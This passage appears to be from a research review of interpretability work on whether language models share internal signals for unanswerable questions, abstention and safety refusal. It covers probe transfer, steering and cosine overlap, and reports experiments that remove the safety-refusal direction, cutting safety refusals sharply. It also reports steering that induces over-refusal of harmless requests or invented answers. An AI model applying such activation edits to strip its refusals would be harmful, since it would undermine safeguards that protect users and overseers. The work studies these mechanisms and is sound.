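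Transfer between math problems and questions about passages is harder to interpret. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to the study changed which layer was best in three models, and that change alone lowered the worst result for math and SQuAD from 0.66 to 0.38. The AUROC of 0.17 is also odd, because it is as far from chance as 0.83. In that model, the probe's scores are related to answerability in the other dataset, but in the reverse direction.

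Before their first run, Kamiński and colleagues decided to call the signals separate if average transfer was 0.65 or lower, or if it was at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Average transfer was 0.72 to 0.83, so no model met the first condition. Four of the six models met the second, two of them narrowly. When the researchers chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset, the signals counted as separate in all six models.

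### Do questions that nobody can answer have their own signal?

The SelfAware probes score about 0.995 on SelfAware and close to 0.5 on SUM. This seems to be the best evidence for a separate signal, but the probes may depend mostly on wording, since a word-only classifier reaches 0.94 on SelfAware. Wording would not help on SUM, where the answerable and unanswerable versions of a problem use nearly the same words.

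A toy example shows how wording can hide a shared signal. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first rises by 1 whenever a question has no answer, for any reason. The second depends on wording, and in a dataset like SelfAware it is 6 higher for unanswerable questions because they come from a different source. A probe trained on this dataset computes

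score = first number + 6 × second number

and separates the questions almost perfectly. In a math dataset with matched wording, the second number contains only noise, which the probe multiplies by 6. Its AUROC falls to 0.59, although a probe on the first number alone would reach 0.92.

Kamiński and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They first repeated the test with KUQ, another set of questions nobody can answer. KUQ probes also transferred poorly to SUM, scoring 0.65 or less in five of six models, although at the layer chosen on four datasets they scored above 0.65 in three models. However, KUQ has the same wording problem as SelfAware.

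They then removed wording from the activations:

1. Describe each question by the words it contains, giving more weight to rare words.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the activation from this description, using training questions only.
3. Subtract the predicted activation from the real one.
4. Train and test the probes on what remains.

For example, suppose one number in the activation averages 3 for questions containing "will" and 1 for the rest. If a question containing "will" has a value of 3.4, subtracting the average of 3 leaves 0.4.

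The third control compared the angles between directions. If "nobody knows" had its own signal, the angle between its direction and the closest mixture of the math and passage directions should be larger than the angle between the math and passage directions. The "angle gap" in the table below is the first angle minus the second, so a positive gap suggests a separate signal.

Angles depend on how the axes are scaled, so Kamiński and colleagues measured the gap again after whitening the activations, which rescales them to vary equally in every direction.

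| Model | SelfAware to SUM | Same, wording removed | Angle gap | Same, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 5.2° | −2.1° |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 8.2° | −0.4° |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.8° | −1.8° |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 6.2° | −2.4° |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 15.9° | 0.6° |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 10.0° | 1.4° |

Removing wording improved transfer in every model and raised it above 0.65 in three. After whitening, none of the remaining positive angle gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero, but three of the negative ones were. Even without whitening, the gap reversed in both Gemma models when MuSiQue replaced SQuAD.

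Whitened angles may be the better guide to transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied probes that detect true and false statements. They compared ordinary cosine similarity with a version that accounts for variation in the test data:

adjusted cosine(a, b) = (aᵀΣb) / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

where a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ records how the test activations vary together. The adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the adjusted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of the probes is accurate there, another whose scores closely follow it must be accurate too.

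These results don't prove that the "nobody knows" questions share a signal with the others. In SelfAware, wording correlates with answerability, so removing the wording signal probably removes part of the answerability signal too. The method also doesn't remove cues that word counts miss, such as sentence structure. A probe still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware after the removal, so some signal beyond individual words remains.

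If that signal were specific to questions that nobody can answer, SelfAware probes should transfer better to KUQ than to mathematics. With wording removed, they did so in four models, but the margin was wide only in Granite (0.78 against 0.53) and about 0.02 in the other three. In both Gemma models, the probes did better on mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues leave the question open and call for a dataset in which the answerable and "nobody knows" questions have matched wording.

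### Invented countries and false assumptions

Wagner partly avoided the wording problem by testing SelfAware probes on questions with very different vocabulary. One set asks ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. In Gemma 2 2B, a SelfAware probe scored 0.76 on this set, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The result comes from one small model. Invented countries also have unfamiliar names, so it's unclear whether the SelfAware probe detected unanswerability or an unfamiliar name.

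The other set was CREPE, the forum questions that sometimes rest on a false assumption. SelfAware probes scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE in five models, slightly below the 0.69 to 0.73 of probes trained on it and above the 0.59 of a word-only classifier. This suggests that the two datasets share a modest signal, but that most of a SelfAware probe's near-perfect score on its own dataset comes from something CREPE lacks.

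### From single questions to conversations

In a conversation, a question can become answerable as the user supplies more information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting tasks into pieces. For example, a user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The average performance of 15 models fell from 90% with the full task to 65% with the pieces, partly because models guessed the missing details, answered too early, and then relied on those answers.

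A probe for missing information could prevent this if it worked in conversations. Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which the user presents a math problem, a small programming task or a set of facts to put into a sentence, one detail at a time. They labelled each of the 1,661 user turns by whether the model had enough information yet. In 21% of the conversations, the user gave all the necessary information before the last turn, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the end of the conversation.

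Probes trained on single questions failed in the middle and late layers, where they normally work best, scoring 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested. They did better in the first one or two layers (0.77 to 0.85), though surface features of the text probably explain part of that result. If a model had used such a probe to decide when to answer, it would have stopped asking for information too soon in 74% to 98% of conversations, typically by one or two turns.

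New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but so did a rule that used only the turn's position in the conversation, because later turns are more likely to have enough information. Comparing only turns with the same number lowered the probes' average to 0.79–0.81. A classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.79, so the probes did almost no better.

### Using a probe to decide when to ask

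A probe that adds nothing beyond the words may still be useful, so Kamiński and colleagues used the conversation probes to decide when the model should ask for more information. At each turn, they converted the probe's score into a probability that information was missing. If the probability was at least 0.5, they instructed the model to ask one clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with one of the details not yet revealed. They trained each probe on conversations other than the one it scored.

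In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much money she raises. This is what happened with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Newly revealed detail | Enough information? | Probe's probability that information is missing | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trays | No | 0.995 | Asks how many muffins are on each tray |
| 12 muffins per tray | No | 0.793 | Asks for the price |
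| $2 per muffin | No | 0.345 | Answers $144 |
| A quarter donated | Yes | 0.403 | Answers $108 |

The probe did not detect that something was still unknown after the third detail, and the model answered too early. The mistake had no lasting effect, because the model corrected its answer when the user mentioned the donation.

The next table shows the percentage of successful conversations. Before the final answer, the recap method proposed by Laban and colleagues repeats everything the user has said.

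| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 76 | 60 | 51 | 81 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 76 | 81 | 46 | 77 |
| Recap | 84 | 83 | 63 | 86 |
| Probe gate | 69 | 68 | 58 | 85 |
| Gate with the true labels | 72 | 68 | 66 | 86 |
| Gate at random times | 51 | 54 | 30 | 58 |

The probe gate beat ordinary replies in Granite and Gemma, did worse in Qwen and made no clear difference in Ministral. It detected missing information fairly well, with 74% to 88% of its interventions coming when something was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of random ones. A perfect detector would have helped only slightly more, and in Qwen it still did worse than ordinary replies. Most of the remaining problem is therefore how the models use the answers they get.

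The researchers also tested the gate on single questions, using probes trained on the other reasons for unanswerability. The gate raised correct behaviour from 32–43% to 52–61%, but a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when necessary reached 58–66%. The cutoff was again a problem, as Lavi and colleagues found for passages. In Qwen and Granite, the gate flagged 94–99% of math problems and no SQuAD questions, although the probes usually still ranked questions within each dataset better than chance.

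Using a probe to decide which questions get an instruction can help more when the model can't follow the instruction selectively. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions in CREPE questions. It objected to 74% of the questions with a false assumption, but also to 57% of the sound ones. When a probe trained on other CREPE questions decided which questions got the instruction, the model objected to only 14% of the sound questions, but also to only 42% of those with a false assumption. When the same number of questions were chosen at random to get the instruction, it objected to 20% of the sound questions and 26% of those with a false assumption.

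### Do sparse autoencoder features generalize better?

A probe combines thousands of numbers, so it can easily absorb wording and other accidents of its training data. A single sparse autoencoder feature has less room to do so. Heindrich and colleagues tested whether such features generalize better, using dictionaries of 131,000 features for Gemma 2. They turned each feature into a detector by fitting only a slope and a constant:

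score = slope × feature activation + constant

Features found on SQuAD transferred unevenly. Searching for features on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, gave considerably worse results than searching on SQuAD. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a passage with a question from a similar example, so they cover only one kind of unanswerable question.

Linear probes were no more dependable. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes, each on a different random sample of SQuAD. The probes had very similar weights, but their accuracy on other datasets varied a lot. A single transfer result may therefore depend partly on the random choice of training examples. Five rewordings of the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference, so sensitivity to the prompt template does not explain the failures.

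The features may transfer poorly because of the sparse autoencoder rather than the model itself. Sparse autoencoders can split a broad concept into several narrow features, each active in its own context. The activations could then contain a general answerability signal that no single feature captures.

*Dr. No* (2026) reports similarly uneven results in models that process both images and text. Steering with selected features improved abstention, but not for every source of unanswerability. The paper suggests that these features capture problems visible in the prompt, whereas a MuSiQue question turns out to be unanswerable only when the model tries to combine facts from several paragraphs.

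### A different uncertainty direction for each type of data

Other evidence for separate signals comes from probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained such probes on 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the probes' directions were close to perpendicular to one another, and most probes did little better than guessing on other datasets.

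Probes transferred mainly between datasets on similar subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any of three sets of math word problems predicted errors on all three, and factual datasets also shared some signal. Transfer was better in models trained to follow instructions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty, which further training can partly unify.

The low cosines may exaggerate the separation. On their own datasets, the best probes for the base Llama model were right only 58% to 76% of the time, so each direction probably contains a lot of random error, which pushes the cosines towards zero. Comparing probes trained on two halves of one dataset would show how large this effect is. The labels also differ from those for answerability, since every question in these datasets is supposed to have an answer.

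*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with probes applied at the end of the model's answer. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. A probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh.

### What transfer can and cannot establish

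Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer does not show that the signals are separate. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on a single dataset fail to find it.

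The set-up of an experiment can also make transfer fail. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred weakly to factual statements. When the prompts instructed the model to assess truth, the same transfer reached an AUROC of 0.96.

However, a probe trained on several kinds of unanswerable question together can detect them all even if they share no signal. Suppose a math problem with missing information raises the first number in an activation by 1, and a question that nobody can answer raises the second by 1. Each number has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe trained on only one kind gets an AUROC of 0.92 on that kind and 0.5 on the other. A probe trained on both can add the two numbers and get 0.84 on each kind.

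A probe trained on several datasets may combine signals specific to each one. Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven datasets worked about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be combinations of specific ones.

Leaving one kind of question out of training is a better test, because the probe can't learn a signal specific to that kind. When Kamiński and colleagues did this in Gemma-4-12B, the AUROC on the omitted kind was 0.73 for mathematics, 0.92 for passages and 0.86 for SelfAware. These are best-case figures, since the researchers picked the layer that scored highest on the omitted kind. Still, the 0.86 is hard to reconcile with a completely separate "nobody knows" signal. A probe trained on SelfAware in the same model scored only 0.51 on SUM, as one would expect if training on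 SelfAware makes a probe rely on wording more than training on the other datasets does.

Good transfer doesn't show that a probe has found a single signal of unanswerability. The datasets may share wording, as SelfAware and KUQ do, or the probe may be detecting the model's decision to abstain. A model can also have both general and dataset-specific signals. After removing the directions that worked on every dataset, Ying and colleagues still found others that worked on one dataset and were close to chance on the rest.

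Training a model to abstain on one kind of unanswerable question can make it abstain on another. Shi and colleagues trained models on math problems with reinforcement learning, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones from SUM. They rewarded the reply "I don't know" on the unanswerable problems. Compared with training on answerable problems alone, this raised abstention on SelfAware's unanswerable questions from 1% to 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 1% to 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the models trained only on math, the result fits a common abstention signal that several kinds of question can activate. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical or scientific problems, so a model that had learned to decline every ordinary factual question would have scored just as well.

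## Do the directions overlap, and does steering one change the others?

A probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question sometimes detects the other kinds, but failing to detect them does not prove that the signals are separate. Researchers have therefore also compared the directions themselves and used the direction for one kind of question to steer replies to another. Most of these comparisons involve safety refusal, which is relevant because if "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" share an abstention signal, ambiguity may well share it too. The results conflict, with published cosine similarities between the directions for missing knowledge and for harmfulness ranging from −0.04 to 0.79.

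### One swapped slot

Itai and colleagues compared ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmfulness in one experiment in November 2026. They built minimal pairs for each by changing one slot in a sentence. For ambiguity, they took clear questions from AmbigQA and either removed the detail that determined the answer or swapped in a name that several things share. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name in a Google query with an invented one. For harmfulness, they replaced the action and object in a harmful instruction with harmless ones. For example, a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock became a request for one on planning a week's meals.

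A language model, Kimi K3, made the swaps and then checked them. After the check, 1,199 pairs remained for ambiguity, 767 for knowledge and 377 for harm. Each direction is the difference in means over 64 pairs, scaled to length 1. The researchers used another 128 pairs of each kind for testing. The main model was Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They repeated the steering in Llama-3.2-3B.

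In Qwen's middle layers, adding the ambiguity or knowledge direction made the model abstain more on the matching type of question, and subtracting any of the three directions made it abstain less on the matching type. For example, one question was about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Without steering, Qwen confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it reasoned that there were several bills and asked which one the user meant. Adding a direction also made the model abstain on questions it should have answered.

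Ambiguous questions were the hardest to distinguish from clear ones in the activations. The researchers measured separation by dividing the gap between the two groups' averages by the variation within the groups. This ratio peaked in the middle layers at 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for knowledge, but did not rise notably there for ambiguity. They suggest that the problem is part of the meaning of an invented name or a harmful action, whereas an ambiguous question differs from a clear one only in a missing detail or a name that could refer to more than one thing.

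Minimal pairs gave stronger steering than separately collected questions for all three kinds, but the comparison favoured the minimal pairs because the test questions came from the same sets.

### How much overlap is a cosine of 0.163?

For each kind, Itai and colleagues took the direction from the layer where steering worked best. The last two columns below are calculated from their cosines.

| Pair of directions | Cosine | Cosine divided by random scatter | Share of one direction's squared length along the other |
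|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and knowledge | 0.163 | 8 | 2.7% |
| Knowledge and harm | 0.190 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity and harm | 0.092 | 5 | 0.8% |

The random scatter follows from the width of the model. In a space of n numbers, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of

1 / √n = 1 / √2560 = 0.02

All three cosines are far too large to be chance overlap between random directions, but they are still small. The knowledge direction accounts for less than 3% of the ambiguity direction.

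Another calculation gives a larger overlap. Suppose each direction is the sum of an "abstain" part, equally large in both, and a perpendicular part of its own. The cosine then equals the abstain part's share of the squared length, which is 16% for ambiguity and knowledge. The 2.7% is the square of this share. Both figures are correct, but the 16% depends on the assumption that everything the directions have in common is about abstaining.

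Random directions are also a lenient baseline. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, and the difference between any two sets of prompts tends to lie partly along these high-variance axes. If nearly all the variation lay along 100 equally important axes, the cosines between unrelated directions would have a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1, and 0.163 would be unremarkable. Du and Hu removed such axes before measuring the cosine of 0.087 between impossible problems and safety refusal. A better baseline would be the cosine between each of these directions and one for something irrelevant, such as whether a question is about sport.

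The cosines are also between directions from different layers, with ambiguity taken from layer 20, knowledge from layer 19 and harm from layer 17. The direction for a single property can change from layer to layer, which would lower a cosine taken across layers. When both directions come from the same layer, the cosine between ambiguity and knowledge rises towards the end of the model, while the cosine between ambiguity and harm falls.

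### Steering one kind with another kind's direction

Subtracting a direction is a stronger test of sharing than adding one. Itai and colleagues found effects across kinds, but not between every pair:

| Direction used | Ambiguous questions | Invented names | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Changed | Changed | Unaffected |
| Knowledge | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Harm | Changed | Changed | Changed |

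For example, when asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, Qwen correctly replied that Pineworth is not a real country. After the researchers subtracted the ambiguity direction, Qwen credited the anthem to the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson. Subtracting the harm direction led Qwen to invent an actress for a film character it had not recalled before.

Such effects could come from the small overlap alone. The researchers moved the activation by 16 units, and a move of that size along the harm direction is also a move of 16 × 0.190 = 3.0 units along the knowledge direction. When they applied each direction to its own kind of prompt, they found noticeable effects even at small strengths, which started at 2 units. A large push can therefore have visible effects through a weakly shared component, even if that component isn't what normally makes the model abstain.

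Overlap does not explain why the effects are asymmetric, since the cosine is the same in both directions. One possible explanation is that the model refuses harmful requests by a wider margin. Qwen refused every harmful test request without steering. Suppose it takes a push of 2 units to change a reply to a harmful request and 1 unit to change any other reply. The table above then follows from the cosines:

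- Ambiguity direction on harmful requests: 16 × 0.092 = 1.5 units, too little.
- Harm direction on ambiguous questions: also 1.5 units, enough.
- Knowledge direction on harmful requests: 3.0 units, enough.
- Ambiguity and knowledge directions on each other's questions: 2.6 units, enough.

The thresholds are invented, but they show that the asymmetry need not reveal anything about how the three signals are connected.

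Some of the apparent transfer to ambiguity may also be transfer to missing knowledge. One test question, labeled ambiguous because it gives no date, asks who edits the Canberra Times. Before steering, Qwen declined to answer, citing a lack of up-to-date information. Subtracting the knowledge direction made it name an editor who does not exist. Qwen had treated the question as one about a fact it lacked, which would explain why the knowledge direction affected its reply. Sorting the abstentions by the reason given in each reply would show how common this is.

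### Refusals that nearly coincide

Son and colleagues found much more overlap between knowledge and safety refusals. Their 213 sets of four prompts cover 20 topics, and all four prompts in a set have nearly the same form. In an example that the researchers gave to the model that wrote the controls, every prompt asks how to find a phone number:

| Prompt | Whose number? | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
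| Knowledge refusal | A character from a novel | Refusal |
| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answer |
| Safety refusal | A named woman in the user's apartment building | Refusal |
| Safety control | The building's management office | Answer |

The researchers started with 600 pairs of knowledge and safety prompts, and filtering left 269 complete sets of four. They then kept only the 213 sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three of the models were the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the other three were copies they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

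Subtracting each control from its refusal gave one direction for knowledge and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. In two newer models, it was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma 3 12B). On a second set of 125 prompts, it was 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B.

The paper also reports a common component of 0.92 to 0.95, which sounds like near-identity. This is the projection onto the line halfway between the two directions, and it contains no information beyond the cosine. If the angle between the directions is θ, each is θ/2 from that line, so the projection is

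cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ) / 2)

For a cosine of 0.79, this gives √(1.79/2) = 0.95. The formula never gives a low number for directions with a cosine of zero or more:

| Comparison | Cosine | "Common component" | Share of one direction's squared length along the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | 0 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Knowledge and harm, Itai and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.77 | 4% |
| Knowledge and safety, Son and colleagues, lowest | 0.70 | 0.92 | 49% |
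| Knowledge and safety, Son and colleagues, highest | 0.79 | 0.95 | 63% |

An overlap of 49% to 63% is still large, and much larger than in the minimal pairs of Itai and colleagues.

### Transfer that works in one direction

Son and colleagues also trained probes to separate refusals from controls. A probe trained on safety refusals worked almost as well on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals did little better than chance on safety refusals. The last column comes from a toy example explained below.

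| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 0.95–0.96 | 0.96 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.82–0.86 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Knowledge | 0.80–0.86 | 0.84 |
| Knowledge | Safety | 0.58–0.63 | 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that safety refusals rely mainly on a shared refusal signal, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later judgment about whether the model has grounds for an answer.

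A simpler explanation is that the knowledge probe could have learned to detect famous institutions, since the instructions for writing the knowledge controls called for widely known real things, such as public institutions. The safety prompts and their controls often lack a famous institution and instead mention someone or something such as a neighbour or a building's management office, so the probe would mark both as refusals.

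In the toy example, an activation has two numbers, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is 1 for any refused prompt and 0 for any control. The second is 1.5 if the prompt names a famous institution, which happens only in the knowledge controls. The knowledge probe computes

score = first number − 1.5 × second number

Knowledge refusals average 1 and their controls average −2.25, so the best cutoff is −0.625. Safety refusals also average 1 and their controls average 0, so both averages are above the cutoff. The knowledge probe labels 96% of the safety refusals correctly but only 24% of the safety controls, for an accuracy of 60%. The safety probe doesn't use the second number and is right 84% of the time on both kinds.

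This reproduces the asymmetry even though the model refuses for the same internal reason in both cases. It also fits the finding that a probe trained to tell knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its shuffled-label baseline by only about 0.11 in AUROC, compared with 0.45 for a probe that told refusals from controls. If knowledge refusals had a strong signal of their own, the two kinds should have been easier to tell apart. The explanation remains an inference, but the researchers could test it. If it is right, the knowledge probe's errors on the safety set should be mostly answerable controls that it marks as refusals.

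### Does the model commit first and specify later?

Son and colleagues propose that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the reason. Their main evidence is a direction that represents what is specific to knowledge refusals in the last layer. Through most of the network, neither knowledge refusals nor safety refusals move activations much along it. In the final layers, the two kinds of refusal move activations in opposite directions along it.

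The opposite signs at the last layer follow from the method. If two directions have equal length, removing the component of each that lies along the line halfway between them leaves exactly opposite remainders. The late growth is informative, but part of it may reflect scale, because the researchers didn't adjust for the overall length of the movement. They got a similar pattern when they took the reference direction from other layers, but that check doesn't address length.

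Some of their other results suggest that the reasons are present early in the network. At the layer where agreement was greatest, a quarter to halfway through the network, 0.32 to 0.39 of each direction's length already lay outside the part they share. The asymmetry between the probes also appeared in the early layers.

There is better evidence that late layers put the reason for a refusal into words. The researchers converted the last layer's directions into word scores in their Llama variant. The common direction promoted "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two kinds of refusal had "presently" at the knowledge end, and "illegal" and "privacy" at the safety end. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control questions, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. In one example, adding only the knowledge-specific part pushed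 the refusal towards uncertainty, and adding the safety-specific part pushed it towards safety. They did not test subtraction, so they did not show that either kind of refusal depends on the common part.

### Directions that barely overlap

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between the directions for safety refusal and for abstaining for lack of knowledge averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. At the layers where the safety direction was strongest, the cosine was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B.

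Aaliyan then removed the safety direction from Llama's activations. Safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, but abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge rose from 82% to 88%, which was not a statistically significant change. If both kinds of refusal depended on the same direction, abstention should have fallen sharply too.

The reverse test was less informative because removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe could read the property perfectly from the activations at its best layer. Several earlier experiments also showed that an accurate probe does not guarantee a direction with much control over the reply. The result shows that this model can still abstain for lack of knowledge without the safety direction, but it does not identify what produces that abstention.

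### Eleven directions that steer alike

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern harmful content, and others involve requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. None of the 11 is specific to missing knowledge about a name.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions for different categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Two estimates of the same category's direction from different samples typically had a cosine above 0.95, so different categories do give different directions.

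Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength still had almost the same effect. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, up from 50% on this deliberately balanced test. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single knob that makes the model refuse more, whichever of the directions is added.

The comparison at full strength hides some differences, because a model that refuses everything cannot refuse more. At about 60% of that strength, the incomplete-request direction made Gemma refuse 47% of harmless requests. Gemma refused 66% to 71% with the other three directions unrelated to harm, and 96% to 100% with the remaining seven. Adding a direction is also the weaker test of what the directions share.

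The stated reason did differ clearly between directions. When steered with the incomplete-request direction, Gemma mostly replied that it did not understand the request, even when it would normally have called the request harmful. The directions for requests beyond its abilities and for requests that treat it as a person made it cite its limits as a program every time. Directions from harmful requests mostly produced moral or legal objections. This agrees with the examples from Son and colleagues, in which the specific part of a direction affected the explanation.

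Removing directions gave less uniform results. In one test, Gemma had refused all requests in the four categories unrelated to harm, and it still refused 34% to 45% of them after a safety direction was removed. So more than half of those refusals depended on something along the safety direction. In another test, removing each of the four non-safety directions in turn reversed at most 5% of Gemma's refusals of such requests. Adding these directions can make Gemma refuse, but it seems able to refuse without them.

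The researchers also searched sparse autoencoder features for a shared core. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they fired on refused harmful or unsuitable prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. In layer 20, 893 features were on all 11 lists. This overlap may overstate the size of the core, because only a small share of a sparse autoencoder's features are active on any one prompt. Many of the 1,000 may never have fired on either group of prompts. Their difference would then be exactly zero, and the same ones could have ended up on every list. A shorter list, limited to features that fired often enough to measure, would be more convincing.

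### How a shared baseline creates overlap

The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 may also overstate how much the kinds of refusal have in common. Ten of the 11 directions have the same baseline, a pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from two unrelated vectors makes the results more similar.

Suppose the average activations for incomplete requests, hate speech and harmless prompts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that no two groups have anything in common. The two directions are then

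incomplete − harmless = (1, 0, −1)

hate speech − harmless = (0, 1, −1)

Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. It comes entirely from the harmless prompts.

The published cosines suggest that the source of the prompts mattered. The four categories unrelated to harm all come from one dataset, CoCoNot. The table shows the average cosine between the directions for those four categories and various safety-related directions, calculated from the values Joad and colleagues report.

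| Safety-related direction | Source of its harmless prompts | Average cosine with the four |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| SorryBench, four directions | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| CoCoNot safety | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

The directions overlap least where the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the others in the contrast, and most where the safety prompts came from the same dataset as the four categories. A direction found by subtracting one dataset from another can reflect differences in style and topic as well as the reason for refusing. Kazei saw this in a smaller model, where the raw difference in means also reflected the topic of the questions and how recent the events were.

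The datasets also define safety differently, so source is not the only explanation for the table. Source also can't fully explain the cosines, because the CoCoNot safety direction was closer to SorryBench's hate-speech direction (cosine 0.88) than to any other CoCoNot direction.

### Why the cosines disagree

In Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.71 between the directions for knowledge and safety refusals. Aaliyan found 0.12 in the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain most of the disagreement.

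The choice of layer does not explain the difference either. Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest cosine, which was 0.79 in Llama 3 8B, but Aaliyan's highest cosine in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was 0.183. Itai and colleagues compared different layers, which probably lowered their cosines somewhat, but by an unknown amount.

Random error lowers cosines too. If two independent estimates of direction a have a cosine of rₐ, and two of direction b have a cosine of r_b, then on average

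observed cosine = true cosine × √(rₐ × r_b)

Suppose noise reduced the cosine between two estimates of the ambiguity direction to 0.5, and the cosine between two estimates of the knowledge direction were 0.9. The observed cosine of 0.163 between the ambiguity and knowledge directions would then imply a true cosine of 0.163 / √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.24, still far below 0.7.

Another difference is whether researchers checked that the model refused. Son and colleagues used only prompts that every model refused, so both of their directions contain a full decision to refuse. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by what the model should do, and Qwen answered some of the questions on which it should have abstained. A toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose refusing shifts an activation by 1 along a shared axis, and each reason shifts it by 1 along an axis of its own. If the model refuses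 every prompt of both kinds, the cosine is 0.5. If it refuses every harmful request but abstains on only 30% of ambiguous questions, the average shifts are (1, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to

0.3 / (√2 × √1.09) = 0.20

This may explain part of the low overlap for ambiguity, but it explains Aaliyan's results less well. With refusal rates of 98% and 82%, as in the removal test, the cosine in the toy example would fall only from 0.5 to 0.44, still far above 0.05.

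Joad and colleagues also report a result that counts against this explanation. They computed one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it refused by mistake, using harmless requests that it answered as the baseline for both. The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.10, so a confirmed refusal is not enough to produce a high cosine.

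This leaves the design of the prompts as the most likely source of the high cosines, though nobody has tested it directly. There are at least three ways it could matter:

- **Matching between kinds.** Son and colleagues used the same topic and sentence for knowledge and safety. Itai and colleagues matched prompts only within each kind, so their knowledge pairs are trivia questions and their harm pairs are instructions. Differences in subject that survive the subtraction would push their directions apart.
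- **Similar edits.** In the phone-number example, both controls replace a person with an organization. Two directions can then overlap because both partly represent "person rather than organization". The instructions for both kinds of control recommended public institutions, so this edit may be common.
- **Sensitive topics.** The knowledge questions cover the same subjects as the safety questions, including private records, covert tracking, malware and self-harm. A model may decline to look up a nonexistent person's phone number partly because the request seems intrusive. The researchers checked that the models refused, and people reviewed a sample of the prompts, but neither check establishes why a model refused.

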